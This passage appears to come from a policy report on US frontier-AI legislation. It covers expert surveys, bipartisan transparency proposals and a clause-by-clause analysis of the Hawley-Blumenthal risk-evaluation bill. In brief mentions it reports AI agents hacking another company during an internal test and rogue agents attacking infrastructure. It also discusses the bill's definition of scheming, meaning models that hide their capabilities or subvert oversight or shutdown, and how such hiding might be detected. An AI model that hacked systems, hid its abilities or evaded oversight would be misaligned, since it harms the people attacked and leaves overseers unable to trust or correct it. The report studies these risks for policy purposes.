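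Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October and gave 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. By mid-October it had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter reportedly covers the dangers of excessive regulation and whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). So the administration, though it praises self-policing, is at least considering compulsory incident reports.

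### What the critics would accept

Most of these critics support some government action:

| Critic | Would accept | Opposes or doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | Some of Muehlhauser's ideas, if officials apply them liberally | Security features on chips; developer liability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transparency rules, audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government | Licences for powerful AI; bans on open-weight models |
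| Ball | Frontier laws that cover large developers | Broad rules written in advance |
| Frank | Safety officers at large AI companies; certificates for staff doing the most advanced research | Broad laws like the EU's AI Act |
| Whitaker | Tests for weapons-related abilities, oversight of the strongest models, incident reports | Broad rules for ordinary AI products |

Whitaker would also spend more on the federal departments that would carry out the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor see improving cyber and biological defences as the urgent job. They want experts to use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and government systems before attackers do. They would extend bug bounties, which pay people for reporting software flaws, beyond technology companies. They would also have trusted experts look for gaps in the safeguards by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.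 The Super Intelligence Force has asked Trump's science advisers to examine similar subjects, including critical infrastructure and biosecurity, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

People who expect superintelligence soon have little reason to oppose better protection for hospitals, although they may doubt that it would stop an AI much more capable than its opponents. Money and organisation are bigger obstacles than disagreement. Congress would have to fund the work, and many agencies and local bodies would have to carry it out, whereas a president acting alone can pressure a handful of AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which they say both sides support.

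Frank's recommendation to rely on existing agencies and laws runs into the same difficulty. In 2019 Trump ordered federal agencies to draw up plans for regulating AI in their own fields. CSIS found that by December 2022 only five of the 41 major agencies had done so, and that only one of the plans was thorough.

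## Whether experts, opponents and the public agree

Many critics of AI laws accept incident reports, outside audits or more technical staff in government, and so do many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. But the evidence for this overlap comes from a handful of essays. Surveys can measure how widely other people share these views, although most of the expert surveys covered topics other than laws.

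### Fifty statements, 51 specialists

The most striking agreement appears in a survey that is now more than three years old. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 leading specialists to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed.

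These are the statements with the most and least support, and some in between that bear on current bills:

| What the companies should do | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a powerful model's risks before release | 98% | 0% |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 0% |
| Restrict who can use powerful models and how | 98% | 0% |
| Commission outside audits before release | 98% | 2% |
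| Hire outside "red teams" to look for flaws by attacking the model | 98% | 2% |
| Monitor how people use released models | 98% | 2% |
| Check research for possible harms before publishing it | 98% | 2% |
| Report accidents and near misses | 96% | 2% |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92% | 4% |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 78% | 10% |
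| Tell a government body before releasing a powerful model | 73% | 10% |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 59% | 15% |
| Adopt a standard framework for managing risk across the company | 57% | 6% |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 57% | 16% |
| Warn people whom a model will harm | 56% | 6% |
| Tell rival companies before releasing a powerful model | 42% | 13% |

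A low score did not always mean opposition. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about the risk framework, and the researchers admitted they should have explained it better.

The top results don't depend much on who failed to reply. Of the 92 people invited, 50 agreed that companies should commission outside audits, so support would still be 54% if all 41 who did not reply had disagreed. On the same assumption, support for telling a government body before release would be only 40%, because 37 people agreed with that.

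The choice of whom to invite matters more. The researchers wrote that their list was probably biased towards people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at the AI companies, and none gave government as their workplace. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

Luke Muehlhauser was also among the 33, although he had found very little consensus on goals two years earlier. The two findings are compatible because Schuett and colleagues asked whether companies should adopt sensible practices, while Muehlhauser had looked for goals that would clearly do more good than harm if pursued.

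Giving people a list of practices to judge also makes them look more united than they are. Asked what was missing, respondents suggested 50 further practices, only two of which came from more than one person. Specialists who agree with nearly everything on a list they are given may still want to campaign for different measures.

### Why a good practice may make a bad law

Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. They called this "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted to find practices that others could work out in detail. They described a path from practice to law in which companies try out practices, the best ideas spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators adopt the standards. They intended their survey to help the best ideas spread.

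Schuett and colleagues' audit statement says that companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Agreement on this still leaves much to do, because even an opponent of regulation can fully accept it. President Trump more or less did so when he signed the White House Accord, which is unenforceable.

An audit law would have to say which models count as powerful, who may audit them, and whether a company may release a model that fails. Each answer gives some people who support the general idea a reason to oppose the law. A specialist might also support voluntary audits but oppose requiring them, fearing that Congress would write today's crude tests into law and companies would stop looking for better ones.

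Support in the survey seemed to fall when a measure involved the government. While 84% strongly agreed with outside audits, only 37% strongly agreed with registering large training runs with a government body, and 25% with notifying one before a release. Company employees were the most enthusiastic group about the list as a whole but the least keen on advance notice. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average for advance notice was 0.55, compared with 1.45 for academics and 1.00 for people at think tanks and nonprofits. With so few people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

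The statement on incident reporting is an exception to the pattern, because 96% agreed with it even though it also mentioned government bodies. But its example was an "AI incident database", so some respondents may have pictured a shared archive rather than a regulator that could fine them.

Events have also changed which practices matter. In the 2023 survey, only 28% strongly agreed that companies should treat a model they use internally much like one they release, though another 50% somewhat agreed. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company during an internal test, and Dario Amodei has asked for a law requiring risk assessments before internal use. The same question would probably get stronger agreement now.

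### What other expert studies measured

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, came closer to asking what advocates should pursue in its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Its researchers sent the survey to 229 people they believed knew the field well, and 107 replied (47%). Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals and could suggest others. They also described their overall plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, and estimated when it would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was.

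This design could have tested Muehlhauser's claim directly. His employer, Open Philanthropy, commissioned the survey, but Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who ask for access and accept its conditions, so they can't serve as public evidence that the field agrees or disagrees. The survey is also old, having run in October and November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A member of the team later regretted that timing, and Rethink Priorities staff thought ChatGPT had opened new chances to influence policy.

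Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 specialists for FAR AI, a safety research organisation (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024). He asked open questions, which can show what specialists bring up without a list in front of them. One question asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to explain how. Seven emphasised regulation, and two others said they were not enthusiastic about it. The most common proposal was compulsory safety testing before release. Three wanted to slow AI development down, and one explicitly opposed doing so.

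The figures of seven out of 17 and 98% measure different things. The seven interviewees thought regulation important enough to raise when asked a broad question about preventing disaster, while Schuett's respondents only had to agree with a sentence. As McLean warns, interviewees who didn't mention regulation may still support it.

The interviews also revealed reasons for disagreement that a rating scale would have hidden. Holly Elmore wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres. Ben Cottier thought regulation could backfire by slowing careful countries while reckless ones carried on. David Krueger compared a poorly supported AI law to a speed limit, which most drivers break a little because they don't take it seriously.

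Four interviewees thought that anything that improves society's understanding of AI is reliably helpful. McLean had worried that such research would also speed up AI development. The interviews persuaded him that it was good "on average", which is a weaker claim than saying it is robustly good.

McLean's 17 interviews include no one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers later drafted the treaty against superintelligence. He approached people there, but none was available. Everyone he interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The interviews can show that some specialists hold a view and why, but not how common that view is.

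From December 2024 to March 2025, a newer survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. It excluded laws by design, so it provides little evidence about them. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area. They judged whether success in an area would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether spending $10 million over two years would bring real progress.

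Six of the ten highest-rated research areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. This supports public funding for the tests that an audit law would rely on, but few people rated each area. The top area, the study of how new abilities appear as models grow, got a perfect score for importance from three people.

Respondents rated several kinds of security engineering as highly important, including controlling access to models and protecting the keys to their weights, but they did not expect spending $10 million over two years to achieve much. A law that required excellent security immediately might therefore be impossible to comply with. O'Brien and colleagues recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years.

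None of these four studies asked specialists to judge a bill or a specific legal duty. The 98% figure measures expert support for outside audits as a company practice, so an advocate who told a senator that 98% of experts support a bill would be guessing.

### When opponents sign the same text

Agreement among people who usually disagree is better evidence about laws than a survey of specialists who already fear AI, which may only show that they think alike. If someone who expects superintelligence soon and someone who distrusts regulation both endorse a measure, its appeal can't depend entirely on one forecast.

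In October 2024 Dean Ball, who opposes most AI regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a joint article for TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, in which they asked for four things:

- companies should tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability
- companies should publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow
- companies should publish their reasons for believing that their models are safe, along with the possible risks
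- employees who raise the alarm should have whistleblower protection

Kokotajlo and other members of the *AI 2027* team then found common ground with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology. Their joint essay appeared in Asterisk magazine in 2025. Part of it is about forecasts. They agree, for example, that researchers have not yet solved the problem of giving AI the right goals. On what people and governments should do, they agree on five points:

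- AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems
- transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial
- governments must become able to track and understand what the AI industry is doing
- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good
- an "intelligence explosion" in secret, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI itself, would be bad, and governments should watch for one

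The two camps want the same information for different reasons. Kokotajlo fears that a company could build something uncontrollable without anyone outside the company knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence about how AI causes harm so that society can build better defences.

Neither list includes licences, chip controls or pauses. The point about spreading AI through the economy would even count against a measure that kept ordinary products from reaching customers. Some advocates will see the lists as the minimum everyone can accept, and therefore too weak. But the lists are the best starting point in the literature for someone looking for uncontroversial measures.

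Even so, a joint article shows only that a few people who were looking for agreement found some. Ball can't commit other critics of regulation to it, and the people who want a ban on superintelligence didn't write either text. People can also mean very different things by "transparency". By 2026 Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish all new AI research and training, which is far more than the four items he had agreed on with Ball, and someone who supports those four items may oppose the broader demand.

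### Local officials

Local politicians and officials in the United States have experience of putting rules into practice, though they are not specialists in AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of them from 2022 and 2023. Overall, 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI, 16% disagreed and 19% didn't know.

The survey also asked which policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050:

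| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% support |
| Retraining for people at risk of losing their jobs to automation | 76% support |
| Regulation that ensures deployed AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" | 72% support |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% support |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% support |
| Bias audits for AI used in employment decisions | 52% support |
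| Universal basic income | 58% opposed |

Officials could support "safe, robust, and fair" AI without choosing a method or accepting a drawback. The item describes a law by the good result it would have, which makes it harder to disagree with. Support was 20 points lower for bias audits in hiring, which are a specific procedure. The two items cover different subjects, so the gap doesn't prove that detail reduces support, but we would expect such a gap if it did.

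Officials were confident about privacy and retraining but often unsure about economic and foreign policy. For example, 27% answered "I don't know" on semiconductor subsidies. Many proposals for reducing existential risk involve chips and relations with China, so officials may often be unsure about those too.

### Voters and data centres

AI became an election issue in November 2026, mostly because of data centres. According to CBS News (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit poll. Large majorities, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed having one built in their community. Most people who opposed a data centre voted for Democrats, but most Republicans in the poll didn't want one nearby either. Most voters also thought AI was doing more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose data centres.

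The wording of a report can change what such a result seems to mean. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centres "a top issue". CBS News called them "a major factor", a description that a voter could apply to several issues, and added that they were not the most crucial issue.

Voters also decided some questions directly. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, counts 41 ballot measures related to data centres, of which 40 passed. They include a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio, but also a Kansas ban on one type of battery storage. Data centre regulation was not on most ballots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), which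 also reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

Public opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for AI safety laws, because few people cite distrust of AI as their reason. Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

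A person who worries about noise and water will be satisfied if the company builds in another county, but the company can train the same model there, so the existential risk is unchanged. Some of the 13% want tighter rules, including one who thought AI should be "proven safe" before any massive deployment. But the survey supports a frontier law much less than its headline figure suggests.

The sample size also makes the result for Republicans uncertain. If about 300 of the 1,000 people were Republicans, the margin of error for that group would be nearly six percentage points, so 52% might not be a majority. The CBS News exit poll interviewed thousands of people and also found a Republican majority, which makes the result more believable.

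People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Democrats won both chambers, but the data can't show how many people changed their vote because of AI.

### Popular measures with few voters behind them

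Salience is political scientists' term for how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. A legislator may have good reason to ignore a large majority if few people in it would base their vote on the issue.

Suppose 700 of a district's 1,000 voters support a law requiring safety tests and 300 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs the law gains 14 votes. If 10% of the opponents would change theirs, perhaps because some work in the industry, the legislator loses 30 and ends up 16 votes worse off, despite siding with 70% of the district. These numbers are invented, but they show why an advocate should ask how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer.

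Data centres may have escaped this problem because people can see them and blame them for high bills. People don't notice incident reports to a federal office in their daily lives. This low visibility can make a modest law easier to pass, since few voters will mobilise against it, but legislators then hear mainly from companies and the small groups that follow the subject.

Broad support can also split over details. Suppose 80% of voters want safety testing, and 60% of those want a government agency, rather than private auditors, to run the tests. Of that group, 55% would cover only the largest companies, and 60% of those would let officials block a model that fails. Then a bill with all three provisions is the first choice of about 16% of voters (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.6). Many of the others might accept that bill as a compromise, but a poll about "safety testing" wouldn't measure how many.

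People who agree on a measure's purpose can still disagree about which companies it should cover. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise California on AI safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting "often imperfect but necessary". A state could base them on the computation used in training or the number of users, and should choose according to its goals.

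Two people could both tell a pollster that they strongly support incident reports, yet disagree about which companies should file them. Someone who worries about extinction will want the reporting threshold to cover the most capable models, including one that a company uses only internally, while someone who worries about fraud or harm to children will care more about a weaker model with 100 million users.

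## Turning a belief about risk into a bill

Disagreements like the one over who should report incidents often appear only when someone writes the rule down. They affect nearly every measure meant to stop AI from escaping human control, because people can share that fear without agreeing on who should do what. One person may expect a company to lose control of a model that its staff are using internally. Another may expect it to happen after a release, or after a thief copies the weights. Each of these scenarios calls for a rule about a different act.

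A law that only required companies to keep their AI under control would not help much, because a judge would have to decide what a company should have done differently. *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a Congressional Research Service guide, makes the related point that a ban may change little if the law provides no way to enforce it.

Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel help members write bills. The office's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012) says a drafter should know what problem the bill solves, whom it covers, who will carry it out, what happens if people disobey, when it takes effect and how it fits with existing law. For frontier AI, that means choosing whom to cover, what triggers the duty, what developers must do, which agency they answer to, what the penalty is, and when the law expires or changes.

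### One bill, six choices

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that answers all six. This is what the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) provides:

| Choice | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Whom to cover | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce |
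| Trigger | The system's training used more than 10^26 operations |
| Duty | Take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request; no release without compliance |
| Agency | Department of Energy |
| Penalty | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Expiry and updating | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it; Congress must approve any new definition of an advanced system |

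Because the bill covers a long list of people, a company that trains a model could not escape the law by transferring the model to someone else. Coverage starts when a developer takes steps to begin training, so officials could ask questions before a dangerous model exists. But the bill has no exemption for small companies and does not define "substantially". A ten-person company that retrains a huge open-weight model for use in hospitals might have the same duties as the large company that built it.

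### How a compute threshold ages

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip that performed 10^15 of them every second would take more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, while 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a company has to plan and pay for a project of that size, so it knows the law will apply before it can know what the finished model will be able to do. The usual drawback, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentions, is that some dangerous systems might fall below the threshold.

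More of them will do so as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations when the law passed would then take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years and about 4.6 × 10^22 after seven, when the programme is due to end. That last figure is less than 1/2,000 of the threshold.

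The threshold can also become too broad over time. If the price of computation halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $9 million in seven years, and companies with ordinary products will begin to cross the threshold. Both rates are invented to illustrate how a fixed threshold can come to miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones.

Even how to count operations is open to argument. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, the bill doesn't specify whether the operations that produced those answers count towards the small model's total.

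Under the bill, the energy secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only after Congress approves it by joint resolution. A joint resolution has to pass in the same way as a bill, so this is a weak way to keep the threshold up to date, which is the purpose Biometric Update describes. Its advantage is that no official could extend the duties to smaller companies without Congress's approval. To make the threshold easier to update, a drafter could let the secretary's change take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

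### Taking the test without having to pass

The bill requires unusually deep access. Testers who have a model's weights can retrain it to see what it would do without its safeguards, which they cannot do through a chat window. But each copy of the weights the government holds is another that could be stolen, and the bill sets no security standard for the department's copies.

Developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them. The department would send each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but nothing in the bill lets officials block a release because of that report. The bill contains no approval step, although Biometric Update describes the programme as handling "pre-market approvals".

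Officials might still gain some informal power. The bill does not say when a developer has done enough to count as participating, so a cautious secretary could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material. *Review* (2025), from the security-legislation blog Chemical Facility Security News, notes that the department would have no formal regulatory role, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would be regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more regulation.

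The testers would collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". One kind is "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. The definition covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it would put one of the main fears of AI safety researchers into law.

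The difficulty is proving that a model is hiding what it can do. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of hacking problems in ordinary use but only 40% when its instructions mention a safety test. An inspector can measure that gap, but would have to infer whether the model was hiding its ability or the extra instructions had confused it.

The definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is even broader. It includes any case where a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so read literally it covers a chatbot that writes 200 words when asked for 100. This does little harm in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the definition only guides what the testers study. But if a law fined companies for every unreported incident, the same definition would require millions of pointless reports. A definition that works in a research programme can therefore work badly in a stricter law.

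The list of incidents also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Their inclusion may attract politicians who care more about jobs than extinction, but it also gives the testers more to do, and the bill provides no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

### Fines and deadlines

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. It is doubtful that this would hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update says it would. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would lose all of it in 50 days, while a large company that earned $5 million a day from a new model could pay the minimum fine and still make money. Because the bill sets no maximum, a court could impose a larger fine, but the bill includes no method for deciding the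 amount. A fine set as a share of revenue would avoid both problems, though it would be harder to calculate.

The seven-year limit should make the bill easier to support for people who share Dean Ball's fear of locking in a bad rule, because they would be voting for a trial. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days and update the recommendation every year, and the options could include nationalising the technology. But the expiry date also means opponents can end the programme just by blocking its renewal.

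The dates also leave gaps. The duties have no starting date, so they would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would stop developers from releasing any model during that time, because they could not yet comply. The expiry date covers only the programme, so the duty to take part in it would remain after it ended, as would the ban on releasing a model without taking part. A court would probably refuse to treat this as a permanent ban on new models, but one more sentence in the bill would have removed the doubt.

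The bill also doesn't address state laws. According to *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a court may then have to decide whether Congress meant to displace them, presuming at first that it did not. The sponsors avoid a fight over preemption by leaving this out, but companies are left unsure which rules they will face.

### "Which department should run it?"

When the Center for AI Policy showed its model legislation to people in Washington, one of the most frequent questions was which cabinet department should run the proposed office, according to Jason Green-Lowe. He and his colleagues hadn't decided, so they studied how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised.

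The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards, was an obvious candidate to enforce AI safety rules. But its staff told CAIP that NIST was not a regulator and was not interested in hosting any enforcement. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024. Green-Lowe doubts that anyone would have learned of NIST's reluctance from academic papers, since they rarely discuss what NIST wants.

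Lawmakers have not settled on an agency either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills that give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce or homeland security, and one that depends on a new agency. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead the testing of models. That role may suit NIST better than the one CAIP requested, because testing is closer to its usual work than punishing companies is.

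Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department also has advantages. Biometric Update points out that the department owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and already does national security research. A new agency could concentrate on AI, but it would have to hire all its staff first. An existing department could start sooner if it had staff to spare.

### Orphaned policies

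Green-Lowe calls a policy "orphaned" when researchers have proposed it but nobody is taking it to the people who could adopt it. In 2025 he listed 11 of them. For most of them, nobody had written a draft that a legislator could introduce or an official could sign.

One was compulsory insurance. Researchers had argued that an insurer would charge careless developers more, and CAIP co-founder Thomas Larsen strongly supported the idea. But besides the minimum amount of cover, CAIP left open how much of a loss the developer should pay itself, which harms a policy could exclude, and how to keep a huge claim from bankrupting the insurer.

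What the law would achieve depends on the minimum cover it requires. Suppose developers must carry $1 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks one of them has a 1% chance each year of causing at least that much damage. The insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year and can offer a discount if the developer becomes safer. But a $1 trillion disaster would cost the insurer the same $1 billion as a $1 billion disaster, so the premium gives the developer no extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would solve this in theory, but insurers seem unlikely to sell that much.

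The gap seems to remain. Lawmakers proposed two bills in 2026 that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, but as Crowell & Moring describes them, neither sets an insurance minimum.

Another neglected proposal was a hotline between the United States and China for AI emergencies. A 2024 article from Lawfare and Brookings had called for one, but Green-Lowe knew of no detailed plan. Someone had to decide who would answer the calls, which incidents were serious enough to justify one, what the Americans should do if nobody in Beijing picked up, and how operators would recognise an AI system imitating an official.

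In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit between the two countries' presidents, Axios reported. This gave the idea the political agreement that Green-Lowe had found missing, but the channel will be of little use in an emergency until the two governments also settle the practical questions he raised.

A third orphaned proposal, the antitrust waiver for safety talks between companies, now has a powerful opponent. Hawley said "no to the antitrust exemption" at a September 2026 hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He objected to companies working together and writing their own rules.

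Green-Lowe wants researchers to write the missing texts. A useful bill can be three pages long, he says, and Congress employs lawyers to tidy up the wording. He would also like research papers to be much more specific. For example, a paper should recommend that the Energy Department hire three people to analyse annual reports on the location of every Nvidia H100 and A100 chip, instead of suggesting that the government could track advanced chips.

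That proposal is easier to cost and to argue about, but it would go out of date quickly. It would miss Nvidia's H200, whose sale to approved Chinese customers the Trump administration agreed to allow in December 2025, according to Lau and colleagues. The drafter could name a level of performance instead of two products, but that threshold would also become outdated.

### "Who's Ted Lieu?"

Well-drafted text is not enough if the people who wrote it don't know any lawmakers, as the journalist Ezra Klein complained in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Klein asked Wiblin which proposals in Congress he found most interesting, and Wiblin mentioned transparency and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. Klein then asked whose proposals he meant, and Wiblin said he wasn't following American policy closely enough to know.

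Klein said his friends who worried about AI risk were often terrified that everyone might die, yet had not read the Senate leader's speech on AI and had never heard of Ted Lieu, a congressman already working on the subject. He thought the people most afraid of AI were not trying to reach policymakers, and that this was partly why policymakers were relying on the heads of AI companies.

He advised having "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer". He expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, perhaps a failure of critical infrastructure or a huge scam that exploited a software flaw. Lawmakers would then pick up whatever proposals were available from people they already trusted. He also thought that about seven people matter on any issue, so advocates should find out who they are and whom they listen to. ControlAI later built such contacts in Britain.

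The summer of 2026 partly confirmed his prediction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) covers the weeks after the hacking incidents and describes many bills that members of Congress had already written, including Lieu's kill switch bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Klein had warned in 2023 that attention often fails to produce a law, and that heated public disagreement can make one harder to pass.

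### How the risk shrank in the Senate

The Senate's first attempts to deal with advanced AI had already shown this. In August 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a federal agency that would register developers, audit their models and issue licences. In April 2024 Romney and three other senators suggested federal oversight of only the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but they did not list loss of human control among those threats.

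Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised the Senate's main effort, a series of nine private meetings with technology executives, researchers and campaigners. The meetings led to a bipartisan road map in May 2024. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found that the road map and related material mentioned existential risk just once. That passage said some participants in one meeting were "quite concerned" that AI could cause severe harm, while others were more optimistic. The road map left legislation to the ordinary committees.

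Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the private format, which they say gave executives extraordinary access and left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations on later bills. Disagreement in the meetings probably mattered too. At one, an IBM executive said that AI did not threaten humanity's existence and that the country did not need a licensing system. A document acceptable to both parties was more likely to record that dispute than to resolve it.

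Every attempt at AI legislation in that Congress had failed by the time it ended in January 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy. Members mostly recommended using existing laws and continuing to monitor AI. The Democrats' working group had produced so little that Senator John Hickenlooper said in November 2026, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports.

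Counting mentions of existential risk is a crude way to judge a proposal, because advocates may get the words into a bill without the powers to act on them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 mentions existential dangers to humanity twice and defines superintelligence at length, yet it would require less of companies than the licensing plan the same senators proposed two years earlier. That plan would have let an agency refuse a licence, while the bill would only let it write a report.

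### Arguing from other aims

If many lawmakers doubt that AI could kill everyone, advocates can appeal to something those lawmakers already care about. Hawley and Blumenthal did this in September 2026 when they asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. They wrote that attacks by rogue AI agents had removed any doubt about the agents' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure".

This argument is honest, because tests for hacking ability would help protect computer networks even if AI never threatened humanity, and the sponsors' bill openly mentions the larger dangers. But the bill fits the incidents less well than the letter suggests. Its ban applies only when a developer gives outsiders access to a model, so it would not have stopped the internal exercise in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The testing programme might have given officials an earlier warning.

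Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends looking for this kind of overlap when governments have lost interest in AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she suggests AI tools for developing vaccines, which would appeal to ministers who want innovation and could also protect people from an engineered disease. She also suggests better monitoring of AI progress and preparation for a major cyberattack. But she warns advocates not to "shoehorn in" safety policies by pretending they serve another goal.

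One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the measure would be worth its cost for the stated aim alone. Suppose a testing law costs $200 million a year. If it prevents $300 million a year in damage from hacking, a senator who thinks extinction is impossible can sensibly vote for it. If it prevents only $50 million, the case for the law depends on the risk of catastrophe, and the advocate should tell the senator so.

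Someone who wants to halt AI development might be tempted to back a strict limit on data centres' water use and talk to legislators only about water. If a company then found a way to recycle its water, the advocate would have to give up or invent another objection. According to Klein, trust is most of what an advocate has, and legislators who noticed this would have little reason to trust the next proposal.

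Klein's own suggestion is a borderline case. He thought that "You need to achieve X before you can release a product" was a stronger political position than asking for a pause. X could be interpretability, and he believed advocates could win a standard strict enough to keep all the major models of 2023 off the market, since nobody knew how to meet it. Klein was not pretending, because he wanted interpretable models for their own sake. But a senator could vote for that standard thinking it was an ordinary quality rule, so an honest advocate would explain before the vote that it would work as a ban.

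Even a sincere overlap in views affects what the final law covers. In October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the existing federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Hawley had told the September hearing that he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and his bill doesn't require anyone to settle that question.

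That makes the bill easier to support, and courts already have experience with the law it extends. But the bill would not apply to a model that deceived its developers without breaking into a computer, or one that helped someone design a virus that infects people. The broader 2025 bill would at least have officials test for such dangers, because its definition of an incident includes scheming and weapons.

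## Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

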